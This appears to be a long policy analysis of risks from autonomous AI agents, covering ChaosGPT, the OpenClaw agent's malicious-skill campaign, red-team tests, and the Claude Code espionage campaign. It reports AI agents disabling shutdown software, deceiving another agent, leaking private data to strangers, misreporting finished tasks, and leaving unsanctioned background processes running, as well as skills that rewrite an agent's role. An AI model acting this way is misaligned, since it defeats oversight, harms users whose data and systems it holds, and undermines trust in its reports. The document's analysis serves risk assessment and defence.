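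A developer that keeps its model weights private can still have them stolen or leaked, and the risk depends on who wants them. A company with SL3 protection can probably keep them from hobbyists and most criminals, who make up most of the people a published model would reach. It probably cannot keep them from a leading state that makes stealing them a priority. A company that gives copies to outside organisations also relies on the security and honesty of every recipient, as Meta did when it let approved researchers download LLaMA.

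## Auto-GPT, ChaosGPT and the least cautious user

A few weeks after LLaMA leaked, a free program called Auto-GPT let people turn OpenAI's models into agents without having the weights. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video-game company, released it on 30 March 2023. Within a week, an anonymous user had told a copy of it to destroy humanity. That copy, ChaosGPT, did some Google searches and posted two tweets. It harmed nobody, but it is a real example of the prediction in the weakest-actor argument that, among many users, somebody will give a model every power they can.

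### How Auto-GPT worked and why it mostly failed

Auto-GPT was an agent framework, ready-made software that anyone could install and connect to a model. Users needed a paid OpenAI account because the models stayed on OpenAI's servers. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. Auto-GPT combined these with a list of available commands and sent the text to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The model's reply contained a plan, some criticism of that plan and a command to run next. Auto-GPT executed the command, added the result to its record and sent the model a new request. The user no longer had to supply the next instruction because the model planned the next step.

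One early user had Auto-GPT research headphones and write up the best ones. The model chose every step in a run like that. It might search the web, open a few results, save notes to a file and then write a summary. The files served as a memory, since the model kept nothing from one request to the next. Auto-GPT could also execute code and exchange messages with other GPT agents, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

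This memory worked badly. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and GPT-3.5's held a few thousand tokens in early 2023. Once a task outgrew the window, the agent lost track of earlier steps and tended to repeat them, sometimes endlessly. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the short window for making agents "go off the rails". Mistakes also built up, because Auto-GPT fed any fact the model invented in one round into the next, usually with nobody reading along to correct it. When the journalist Will Knight asked for a public figure's email address, Auto-GPT couldn't find the right one.

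Agents that kept repeating themselves were also expensive. GPT-4 cost at least $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens. At those rates, a step with 6,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens cost 21 cents, so an agent stuck for fifty such steps spent about ten dollars without making progress. Later frameworks, including OpenClaw, run much the same agent loop with far better models.

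### What ChaosGPT did

The video of ChaosGPT appeared on YouTube on 5 April 2023. Its maker had modified Auto-GPT and described the agent as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The agent's five goals were to wipe out the human race, rule the world, spread chaos, manipulate people into obedience and live for ever. The maker also switched on continuous mode, in which Auto-GPT carries out commands without waiting for approval. The user typed "y" in response to a warning that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize", according to Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*.

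The model's first plan was to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. ChaosGPT searched Google and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The model's next plan was to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. ChaosGPT then started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research, but this agent replied that it was focused only on peace. The model produced a plan to deceive the second agent into ignoring its programming. The plan failed, and ChaosGPT went back to Google.

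VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reported that the total effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The Decoder noticed that the model's plan for gaining power involved manipulating people only within the law, even though it had been asked to destroy humanity. The video had more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme.

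The user may well have meant the whole thing as a joke, but that makes little difference to the weakest-actor argument, which requires only that somebody turns the checks off. Six days after Auto-GPT's release, he did so with the worst goal he could think of, and filmed it. He could give ChaosGPT only a browser, some files, the ability to run code and a Twitter account. The case supports the claim that somebody will give an agent all the access they can. But the model was not beyond its developer's control, because ChaosGPT depended on OpenAI's API and OpenAI could have ended the experiment by closing one account.

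### The weakest-actor argument and its arithmetic

The worst use of a model depends on the largest amount of power that any of its holders grants it. The developer can keep the power it grants low in its own products, and most other holders may do the same, but adding holders can still raise the maximum and can never lower it.

The chance that at least one of *N* holders grants full autonomy is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> if each holder independently grants it with the same probability *p*.

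Casper and colleagues put the monthly downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at over three million, so we can use three million for *N*. If *p* is one in a million, then (1 − 0.000001)<sup>3,000,000</sup> is about 0.05, and the chance that somebody grants full autonomy is about 95 per cent. When *p* is this small, the result depends almost entirely on *Np*, the expected number of reckless holders, which is three here. Persuasion is therefore a weak remedy. A campaign that halved *p* would only lower the chance to 78 per cent, and getting it below 5 per cent would take a *p* nearly sixty times smaller.

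Nobody has measured *p*, so one in a million is only an illustration. *N* is also uncertain, because the number of downloads can differ from the number of people deciding how to use the model. vLLM is a free program for running models on servers, and its guide to a recent DeepSeek model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, includes a script that downloads the weights before starting the server. A company that sets up a hundred new machines this way may add a hundred downloads after one decision. Other people download a model and never run it. If only one download in ten represents a separate decision about autonomy, the 95 per cent falls to 26 per cent, and at one in a hundred it falls to 3 per cent. Download counts can also be too low, because people share copies by other routes and many use an open-weight model through a hosting company without downloading anything.

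Holders also don't decide independently. They install the same few frameworks, keep the default settings and follow the same online guides. If everyone accepted one default, there would be only one decision, and the chance that anyone grants full autonomy would be *p*, however large *N* is. For a given average *p*, shared habits generally make it less likely that at least one holder is reckless, but they also mean that when one is, many others probably are too. The people who write the defaults therefore have more influence than the formula implies, though not over a user who deliberately changes the setting, as ChaosGPT's user did.

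### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to people who all mean well. In its model, each of *N* people can take some action alone, and each wants to take it only if it would benefit everyone. Nobody knows the action's true value, *V*\*. Each person's estimate is *V*\* plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead.

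A harmful action will happen if just one person makes a sufficiently optimistic error. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that an error is no greater than *x*. Each person wrongly approves the action with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*), and the chance that at least one of *N* people acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one person has a 16 per cent chance of getting it wrong, but among four people the chance that somebody acts is about half. This happens even though no one in the group is biased, because the most optimistic estimate determines whether the group acts, and the average estimate would have been much closer to the truth.

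Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin reportedly expected a few rabbits to do little harm and provide some hunting.

The curse offers one possible explanation for the value of *p*, which the weakest-actor argument leaves open. In the model with normal errors, a *p* of one in a million corresponds to an action so harmful that a person would have to overestimate its value by 4.75 standard deviations to approve of it. Among three million well-meaning people acting independently, at least one would probably still approve. This calculation assumes that human misjudgement follows the normal curve that far into its tail, and there is no evidence that it does.

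Motive matters more for remedies. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone hold back enough to cancel the bias. They might pool their information, take a vote, or privately demand a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold for acting rises from zero for a lone agent to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online reply, similarly warns against treating the curse as a flaw of agents in general. But these remedies work only on people who care about the common good and, for the most part, realise that others face the same choice, whereas ChaosGPT's user wasn't trying to work out whether human extinction would be good.

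The remedies fit the decision to publish weights much better. A limited number of developers can train a strong model, they know who the others are, and any one of them can make an irreversible release that the rest consider unwise. Bostrom and colleagues cite a precedent from biology. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. Nobody could convene a similar conference for the millions of people who might download a model.

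There is also a case for unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters have often been right, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. They suggest that such successes may be more memorable than failures, and add that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes their concession about history. The argument has some force for open weights, because the formula applies equally to good deeds. If each of three million holders has a one-in-a-million chance of discovering a serious flaw in a model, somebody will probably discover it. Casper and colleagues credit the open release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

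### From a reckless user to actual harm

The 95 per cent figure is the chance that somebody grants full autonomy, not the chance of a disaster. Let *q* be the probability that a run with full autonomy does serious harm. The chance of at least one harmful run is then 1 − (1 − *pq*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is 3 per cent if *q* is one in a hundred and *p* and *N* are the same as before. Most objections to the weakest-actor argument amount to reasons for thinking that *q* is small.

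A reckless user may lack money, hardware or access. Money is a much weaker obstacle than it was for Auto-GPT's users. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 model, released in October 2026, costs between $0.59 and $1.19 per million output tokens, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. GPT-4 cost $60 per million in 2023. Hardware still rules out running the DeepSeek model at home, because it needs at least 614 gigabytes of graphics-chip memory, according to vLLM's guide. A user can instead send requests to a hosting company. That company can close his account, but because the weights are open, he can move to another host.

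Lack of access is the most solid of these obstacles, although the access a user can grant limits some kinds of harm more firmly than others. ChaosGPT could look up the Tsar Bomba but had no way to get a nuclear weapon, and a better model with the same access would not have had one either. Where software is the only barrier, a capable agent might get in by itself, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

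A second objection is that defenders hold the same models and would far outnumber, say, three reckless people in three million. This objection is sound where defenders can find and repair a weakness before anyone exploits it. But a repair protects only the people who install it, and an attacker may need just one organisation that has not. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse of their curse, and it applies here. One person can spoil a project that needs everybody's cooperation, as defence against an infectious disease sometimes does.

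The objection that best explains ChaosGPT is that the model was not good enough. While a model is too weak to do serious harm, *N* doesn't matter, because no holder can do serious harm with it. That protection ends for all of them when a better open-weight model comes out. In December 2025, Transformer wrote that DeepSeek's V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and that it knew of few concrete cases in which anyone had used DeepSeek's models to cause serious harm, apart from some reported cyberattacks. In DeepSeek's own tests ten months later, V4.1 Flash-1017 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one software-development benchmark. Its context window holds over a million tokens, so the limited memory that ruined many Auto-GPT runs is much less of a protection now. However, DeepSeek chose to report those benchmark scores, and a dangerous task would require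 more than writing software well.

### Whether the model goes along with it

A capable model may still refuse, or stop when told to. The second agent in the ChaosGPT video, which ran on GPT-3.5, is a small example: it refused to help. If The Decoder is right that ChaosGPT also ran on GPT-3.5, the same model went along with the plan under one prompt and refused under another.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested V4.1 Flash-1017 for this kind of disposition. It ran 34 evaluations of the model as an agent, to see whether it would exceed a user's instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. When warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. It did so in 2 per cent when the instructions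 explicitly told it to allow shutdown. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it. Fangcun's researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". The model nevertheless did better than DeepSeek's earlier V4 systems in several tests, including ones on blackmail and access to dangerous tools.

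Fangcun warned that the model often appeared to recognise a test, so these percentages may not reflect its behaviour in ordinary use, and it isn't obvious whether it would behave better or worse. Fangcun ran its tests from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek released this version on 17 October, so any earlier runs must have used a different model, perhaps for comparison. DeepSeek called the new version a minor update, as The Straits Times reported in *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*, so a large difference between the two is less likely but still possible. Disabling a shutdown program to finish a task is also not evidence of a wish to hurt people, and the user can still switch the machine off.

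DeepSeek published the model's weights on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a Chinese equivalent, under the permissive MIT licence, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Fangcun tested the model through DeepSeek's public API, and a downloaded copy may run differently. For instance, the "high" reasoning setting corresponds to 75 on a scale of 1 to 100 on the API, but to 50 in vLLM. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, computing power or special access, which makes the findings more credible than a developer's tests of its own model.

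The drop from 39 to 2 per cent is encouraging for careful users, since a plain instruction removed most of the problem. Such an instruction offers much less protection against the least cautious user, because whoever sets up an agent also writes its instructions. A careless user may never think to mention shutdown. A user like the one who ran ChaosGPT could tell the model to resist it, and could also fine-tune the model until it did if the weights were on a machine he controlled.

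## OpenClaw: a third-party agent built on closed models

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people install on their own computers and control through chat messages. It runs the same basic loop as Auto-GPT, but by 2026 models had become good enough to make such an agent useful. Its author, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, first built it around Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI could stop serving their models to people who used OpenClaw, but neither company decided which files, accounts and programs the agent could reach.

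### From Warelay to OpenClaw 2.0

Steinberger released the program on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, and by January he was calling it Clawdbot. After Anthropic made a trademark complaint, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026. He found that name awkward to say and changed it to OpenClaw three days later.

That same week the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, which brought OpenClaw much attention. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks. By 2 March OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on GitHub and 47,700 forks, which are separate copies that other programmers can modify. These figures don't measure how many people used OpenClaw, because a star is only a bookmark and one person can register many agents.

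Imitation by large companies is better evidence of demand. According to *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026), nearly every major Chinese technology company had launched an equivalent by May, and the chipmaker Nvidia had built its own version, NemoClaw, on OpenClaw's framework. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was testing an OpenClaw-based product internally.

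On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) followed in October.

### What runs on the user's machine

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs continuously on the user's computer or on a rented server. It connects the model to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. It can also execute shell commands and operate a web browser, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which analysed the code as it stood in February.

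The agent stores its memory and instructions in plain text files. `MEMORY.md` holds facts worth keeping, daily logs record what happened, and files such as `SOUL.md` and `AGENTS.md` describe the agent's personality and working rules. The gateway adds the instruction files to the model's input on every turn. The agent can edit all of these files, so one conversation can change how it behaves in later ones.

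Scheduled wake-ups let OpenClaw work without a new message from the user. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) gives the example of an agent that watches a mailbox for security warnings from software suppliers. The user describes the job in `HEARTBEAT.md`, and every 30 minutes, by default, the gateway prompts the model to follow that file. The model requests the new emails and the gateway fetches them. If one names a product she uses, the model writes an alert and the gateway sends it to her on Telegram. If not, the model returns `HEARTBEAT_OK`, which the gateway discards. The agent therefore calls the model at least 48 times a day, even when there is nothing to report. Users can also schedule "cron jobs", which run at set times.

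Users extend the agent with skills, which are folders containing a file of written instructions, `SKILL.md`, and often scripts. Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) points out that the scripts can run directly on the computer without the model inspecting them.

OpenClaw's model is set in its configuration, and the example in the documentation uses `anthropic/claude-opus-5`. FitzGerald notes that a one-line command switches to ChatGPT or to an open-weight model such as DeepSeek. The memory, connected accounts and permissions stay in the gateway, so they carry over to the new model immediately, even though its capabilities differ.

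### The permissions people gave it

OpenClaw can by default reach all local files, credentials and services on a personal computer, according to Shapira and colleagues. Users commonly connected their email, calendars and messaging accounts as well. A project maintainer known as Shadow warned on Discord that if you can't use a command line, OpenClaw is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely".

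Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, was more cautious in its manual mode, which stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. But users could turn off nearly all of those checks, so they didn't need OpenClaw to give Claude broad access to a laptop. Consumer assistants were also gaining access to very private data. By May, FitzGerald writes, Google's Gemini could search a user's photos, read group chats and order food through phone apps, while ChatGPT could shop and connect to medical records.

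The larger difference was who decided what the software could connect to. Google and OpenAI chose which services their assistants could use, and could remove one that caused trouble. An OpenClaw user could connect the agent to anything a program on their computer could reach, and could leave it running overnight.

OpenClaw's programmers still influenced most users through the default settings. According to Help Net Security, version 2.0 blocks any network installation that would let strangers access the agent without a password or other authentication. But that version left the sandbox, which isolates untrusted code from the rest of the computer, off by default, and it stored passwords and API keys unencrypted.

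### A dating profile and a thousand malicious skills

In February 2026 Jack Luo, a computer science student, found that his OpenClaw agent had made him a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site for agents acting on behalf of people, and was screening possible matches. He had set it up to explore what it could do and join platforms for agents, but hadn't told it to look for a date. He complained that the profile didn't represent him accurately. The harm was slight, but it happened without an attacker. Luo had given the agent a vague instruction and enough access to carry it out in a way he didn't expect.

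The worst documented incident began on ClawHub, a marketplace where anyone with a `SKILL.md` file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill. In late January the firm Koi Security started auditing the marketplace, and on 1 February it disclosed a campaign later known as ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that attackers had published skills under names close to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings. The skills installed programs that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and the API keys that give access to paid models.

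Much of the campaign used an old trick in which a skill displayed a fake error message with instructions for the user to paste in a command. The command installed a password-stealing program called Atomic Stealer (*ASTELD*, 2026). *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and found that 607, or 86 per cent, required the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first.

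The size of the problem depends on who counted and when:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 341 of 2,857 skills (12 per cent) | Koi Security's first audit |
| At least 824 of more than 10,700 (about 8 per cent) | A later scan of a larger marketplace |
| At least 1,184 | Skills that another security team had traced to twelve accounts by 5 February |
| 76 | Skills that one group of researchers confirmed by hand |

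The last figure comes from *Technical Report: Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). The researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged, and they counted republished copies of the same skill separately. All four figures count listings, not victims, and the attackers' fake downloads make it hard to estimate how many people installed the skills.

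*Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that one account published 677 of the 1,184 malicious skills, though *ASTELD* attributes only 354 to the single attacker it names. By either count, one person with a free account could put hundreds of malicious skills in front of OpenClaw's users. Those users had granted broad permissions to an agent they trusted, and each skill they installed let a stranger use some of those permissions.

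Some skills attacked the agent's instructions instead of the computer. Two of those in *MalSkillBench* redefined the agent as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent", and a helper script rewrote its prompt to make gaining influence and spreading itself part of its task. A virus scanner looks for harmful code and may miss harmful instructions written in English. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a study of disagreements between three scanners, argues that reviewers must also consider what a skill is for, what authority it requests and where it sends data. Most of the malicious skills researchers have collected so far, however, are conventional malware packaged as skills.

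### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira and colleagues tested what happens when strangers can talk to an OpenClaw agent. They set up six agents, each on its own isolated virtual machine, with email, a Discord account and unrestricted use of the command line. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. They found at least ten significant security breaches.

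Most of these began with a polite request from someone who was not the agent's owner. The two Claude agents created, listed and transferred files for a stranger who gave no reason. After another stranger claimed to be short of time, an agent called Ash, running on Kimi, gave him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to provide a social security number from an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it with the number, bank account and medical details unredacted.

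In another test, a researcher told Ash a made-up password and then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher twice approved a more drastic option, Ash erased its own email set-up, and its owner had to reinstall the software. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

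Two agents also answered each other for at least nine days because a researcher had told them to. They used about 60,000 tokens, which would have cost at most $3.60 even at GPT-4's 2023 prices. It was more worrying that Ash, when asked to monitor a file, started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the job was finished. The programs would have kept running on the owner's machine even if no one used the model again.

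The study shows that these failures can happen, but it gives no failure rates and was not meant to. The researchers had removed every restriction on tools, which a careful owner would not do. Because they tried different things on different agents, the results don't show which model was safer. The results do show that agents on both the closed model and the open-weight one could obey strangers when the same scaffold gave them the means.

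The agents rarely used the autonomy they had. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work independently. This may be partly because heartbeats and cron jobs often failed to run, but the researchers did not see the agents take more initiative after a February update fixed some of the faults.

Companies that repackage OpenClaw can make it safer or less safe. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) compared it with five derived products. In the tests, attempts to steal credentials never succeeded against OpenClaw itself, but they succeeded 7 per cent of the time against MaxClaw and 86 per cent of the time against QClaw. Judging by the percentages, each product probably faced only about 14 of these attacks, and the results may reflect the products' underlying models as well as their software.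 Small differences between products therefore mean little, but the gap between 0 and 86 per cent is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

### Anthropic's subscription rules

A Claude subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, while a customer of Anthropic's API pays for every token. An agent that runs every half hour can use the model far more than a person typing questions, so running OpenClaw on a subscription was cheap for users and expensive for Anthropic. Early in 2026, Anthropic's servers began rejecting some third-party programs that used subscription log-ins. *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*, from Engineer's Codex, reports that Anthropic also changed its documentation to forbid such log-ins in "any other product, tool, or service", and then said that nothing was changing.

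On 3 April Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, announced that from 5 April Claude subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw and similar tools (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers, citing unsustainable demand*, 2026). Subscribers could keep using Claude in OpenClaw if they bought extra usage or an API key. Cherny cited capacity, saying "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." Steinberger had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change and won a week's delay. He accused the company of copying popular OpenClaw features into its own product before locking out the original.

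This was a commercial measure. An agent with an API key had the same shell, mailbox and unvetted skills as it had on a subscription. Anthropic did not ask users to turn on a sandbox or limit the agent's permissions. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) said Anthropic gained tighter control over pricing, rate limits and margins. The higher price could have reduced risk indirectly, since users who pay for each wake-up have a reason to schedule fewer. techAU's *Anthropic cuts off OpenClaw access for Claude subscribers* said heavy users might go from a monthly fee to hundreds of dollars. Cherny himself limited the increase by contributing changes to OpenClaw that made it cheaper to run on the API.

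The cut-off was brief. By 21 April Anthropic staff had told the OpenClaw team that its agents could again work through the Claude Code program on a user's computer, according to ClawdBytes' *Anthropic says OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again* (2026). Anthropic then planned to give third-party use a separate monthly allowance from 15 June, worth $20 to $200 depending on the subscription, as the code-editor company Zed explained to its customers. Anthropic paused the change on that day. Its notice, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), stated that third-party apps still drew on ordinary subscription limits.

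Practice may have been less consistent than the notice suggested. In July a programmer reported that he still had to pay per token when he logged in to Pi, another third-party agent, with his Claude subscription. Invidious Musings' *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduces the warning he saw. On 7 October Anthropic added monthly API credits to several of its plans, which makes the approved route, API access, cheaper but does not block subscription logins.

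Anthropic's written rules are stricter for developers than for users. *Legal and compliance* bars third-party developers from offering a Claude log-in inside their own apps, handling users' log-in details or routing requests through users' subscriptions. Users may still sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, including one that another company hosts. The ban on handling log-in details improves security because fewer programs store details that a thief could steal. It protects the account but does not limit what the agent does with the user's files.

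### OpenAI's hiring of Steinberger

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger would work on the "next generation of personal agents", techAU reported. OpenAI gained the person who had built the most popular product of this kind, and its models remained available to OpenClaw users after Anthropic's cut-off. But OpenAI could not withdraw OpenClaw, because the code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and modify it, and tens of thousands of forks already existed. Steinberger's move may influence what OpenClaw's programmers choose to build, but it did not remove any agent's permissions.

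The clearest safety measure came from a customer, the Chinese government, which in March 2026 restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing the risk that it could leak or delete data. An office that obeys such an order keeps the agent away from its files, whichever model the agent runs on. The order did not restrict employees' use of OpenClaw on their laptops at home, and several Chinese local governments were meanwhile offering support to firms that built on it.

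### What an API provider can see

A company that serves a closed model receives everything the scaffold sends to it, which for OpenClaw includes the instruction files, tool descriptions, user's messages and tool results. Help Net Security points out that the model provider still gets every message in OpenClaw's incognito mode, which only keeps a conversation out of the usual records on the user's disk. File names such as `SOUL.md` and a request every 30 minutes would be strong clues that an account was running OpenClaw. Anthropic's servers sent some third-party programs an error message saying that their log-in was valid only for Claude Code, which shows that the company could distinguish at least some of them from Claude Code.

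Those clues are easy to remove, because whoever controls the scaffold can rename the files and change the timing. OpenClaw can also pass its requests through the user's own copy of Claude Code, so they reach Anthropic from the company's own software.

Even a provider that recognises OpenClaw can't verify what the agent is allowed to do. A request to delete a folder looks the same whether it will run on an isolated test machine, like those of Shapira and colleagues, or on a laptop with the only copy of someone's accounts. The provider doesn't know whether a person approved the command. It sees a name on a message but can't independently check that the sender owns the agent. If a skill starts a script, the provider sees only the output it returns, and Ash's two background programs could have run for months without returning any.

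Account records don't always show who is using a model. The ClawHavoc attackers were stealing API keys, and anyone using a stolen key looks to the provider like the key's owner. Deception by the user is even harder to detect, as Anthropic found in the espionage campaign that ran through Claude Code.

To control an agent's permissions, a provider would have to allow only scaffolds that it runs or can inspect. Anthropic has come close to this for subscriptions, but it sells API access so that customers can build their own software.

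### When a blocked user changes the model

OpenClaw makes it easy to leave a provider. The set-up program in version 2.0 searches the user's computer for existing AI access, including log-ins for Claude and ChatGPT and models installed through Ollama or LM Studio, two programs for running open-weight models at home. A user who loses one provider may therefore have a replacement ready.

Anthropic's restrictions gave other companies a chance to offer alternatives. On 27 March, a week before Cherny's announcement, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) addressed Claude subscribers whose agents had stopped working. It suggested that they run an open-weight model either on a hosting company's servers, which it presented as the fastest way back to a capable agent, or on their own hardware, for privacy and "full control". Axios reported in April that some users were looking into local models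 to escape usage limits. There is no public count of how many switched.

When a user runs an open-weight model through a hosting company, that company receives the prompts instead of Anthropic and can interfere in ways the user never sees. Shapira and colleagues found that an agent running on Kimi K2.5 repeatedly stopped with an "unknown error" while answering questions about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai and about research on censorship in language models. They attributed this to Moonshot's API. Running Kimi on the user's own machine would avoid any filter on Moonshot's servers, but not refusals trained into the weights.

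A user who runs a model locally has no account for a developer to close, and he can fine-tune away the model's refusals while the gateway still gives it the same files, mailbox and passwords. A developer that blocks a reckless user can therefore end up with less influence over him than before. This is a reason to watch some suspicious accounts before closing them, but a weak one where the closed model is much better than anything the user could run instead, because the block then reduces what his agent can do. In April, when Anthropic imposed its cut-off, The Decoder still considered Claude the strongest model available and thought it probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic.

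Users can also swap models inside an AI developer's own agent software. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that programmers have found ways to run Claude Code with cheaper models from other companies, including OpenAI. Anthropic loses the sale of its model, but its permission prompts still control the substitute model's access to the user's files unless the user turns them off.

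## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers had built their own scaffold and connected their own tools, so Anthropic had not chosen what Claude could reach. But Anthropic still received the requests, so it could study them, close the accounts, warn victims and change its safeguards. A developer could not have done any of this if the hackers had run its open-weight model on their own machines.

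### How the campaign worked

The group went after roughly thirty organisations, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

A human operator would enter a target, and the group's framework would split the attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude and carry results from one job to the next. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms running defensive tests. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for security testing. People decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take.

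Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review. In a shorter summary, Anthropic put the human contribution at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Anthropic also claimed at first that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

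The estimate seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system and "human intensive" in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the attacks themselves would have taken about ten people without Claude. Claude also slowed the operators down by reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret, so people had to check its results.

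### What Anthropic could do about it

In the ten days after it noticed the activity, Anthropic mapped the operation, closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It has not said how long the group had been active before then. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, testified to Congress that the group had used a sophisticated network to get around Anthropic's safeguards and detection before the company caught it (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

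Closing the accounts ended the group's access to Claude, but the group still had whatever it had stolen and the framework, which it could try to connect to another model. Anthropic found signs that the hackers had also given other teams access to some networks, which those teams could use without Claude. Victims who were warned could change their passwords and lock those teams out, so the notifications may have done more good than the bans. Anthropic also improved its classifiers, the automated filters that flag suspicious use, and began work on a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

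### Doubts about the report

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that defenders can look for on their networks. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing products could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs, though this doesn't let the public check the report.

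Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up, which ones ordinary tools would have done as well, or how reliable Claude's output had been. Anthropic's examples give working times but no success rates, so her objection still holds. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had taken up the report that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Both companies had a commercial interest in the argument, since Anthropic sells closed models and Meta had published open-weight ones.

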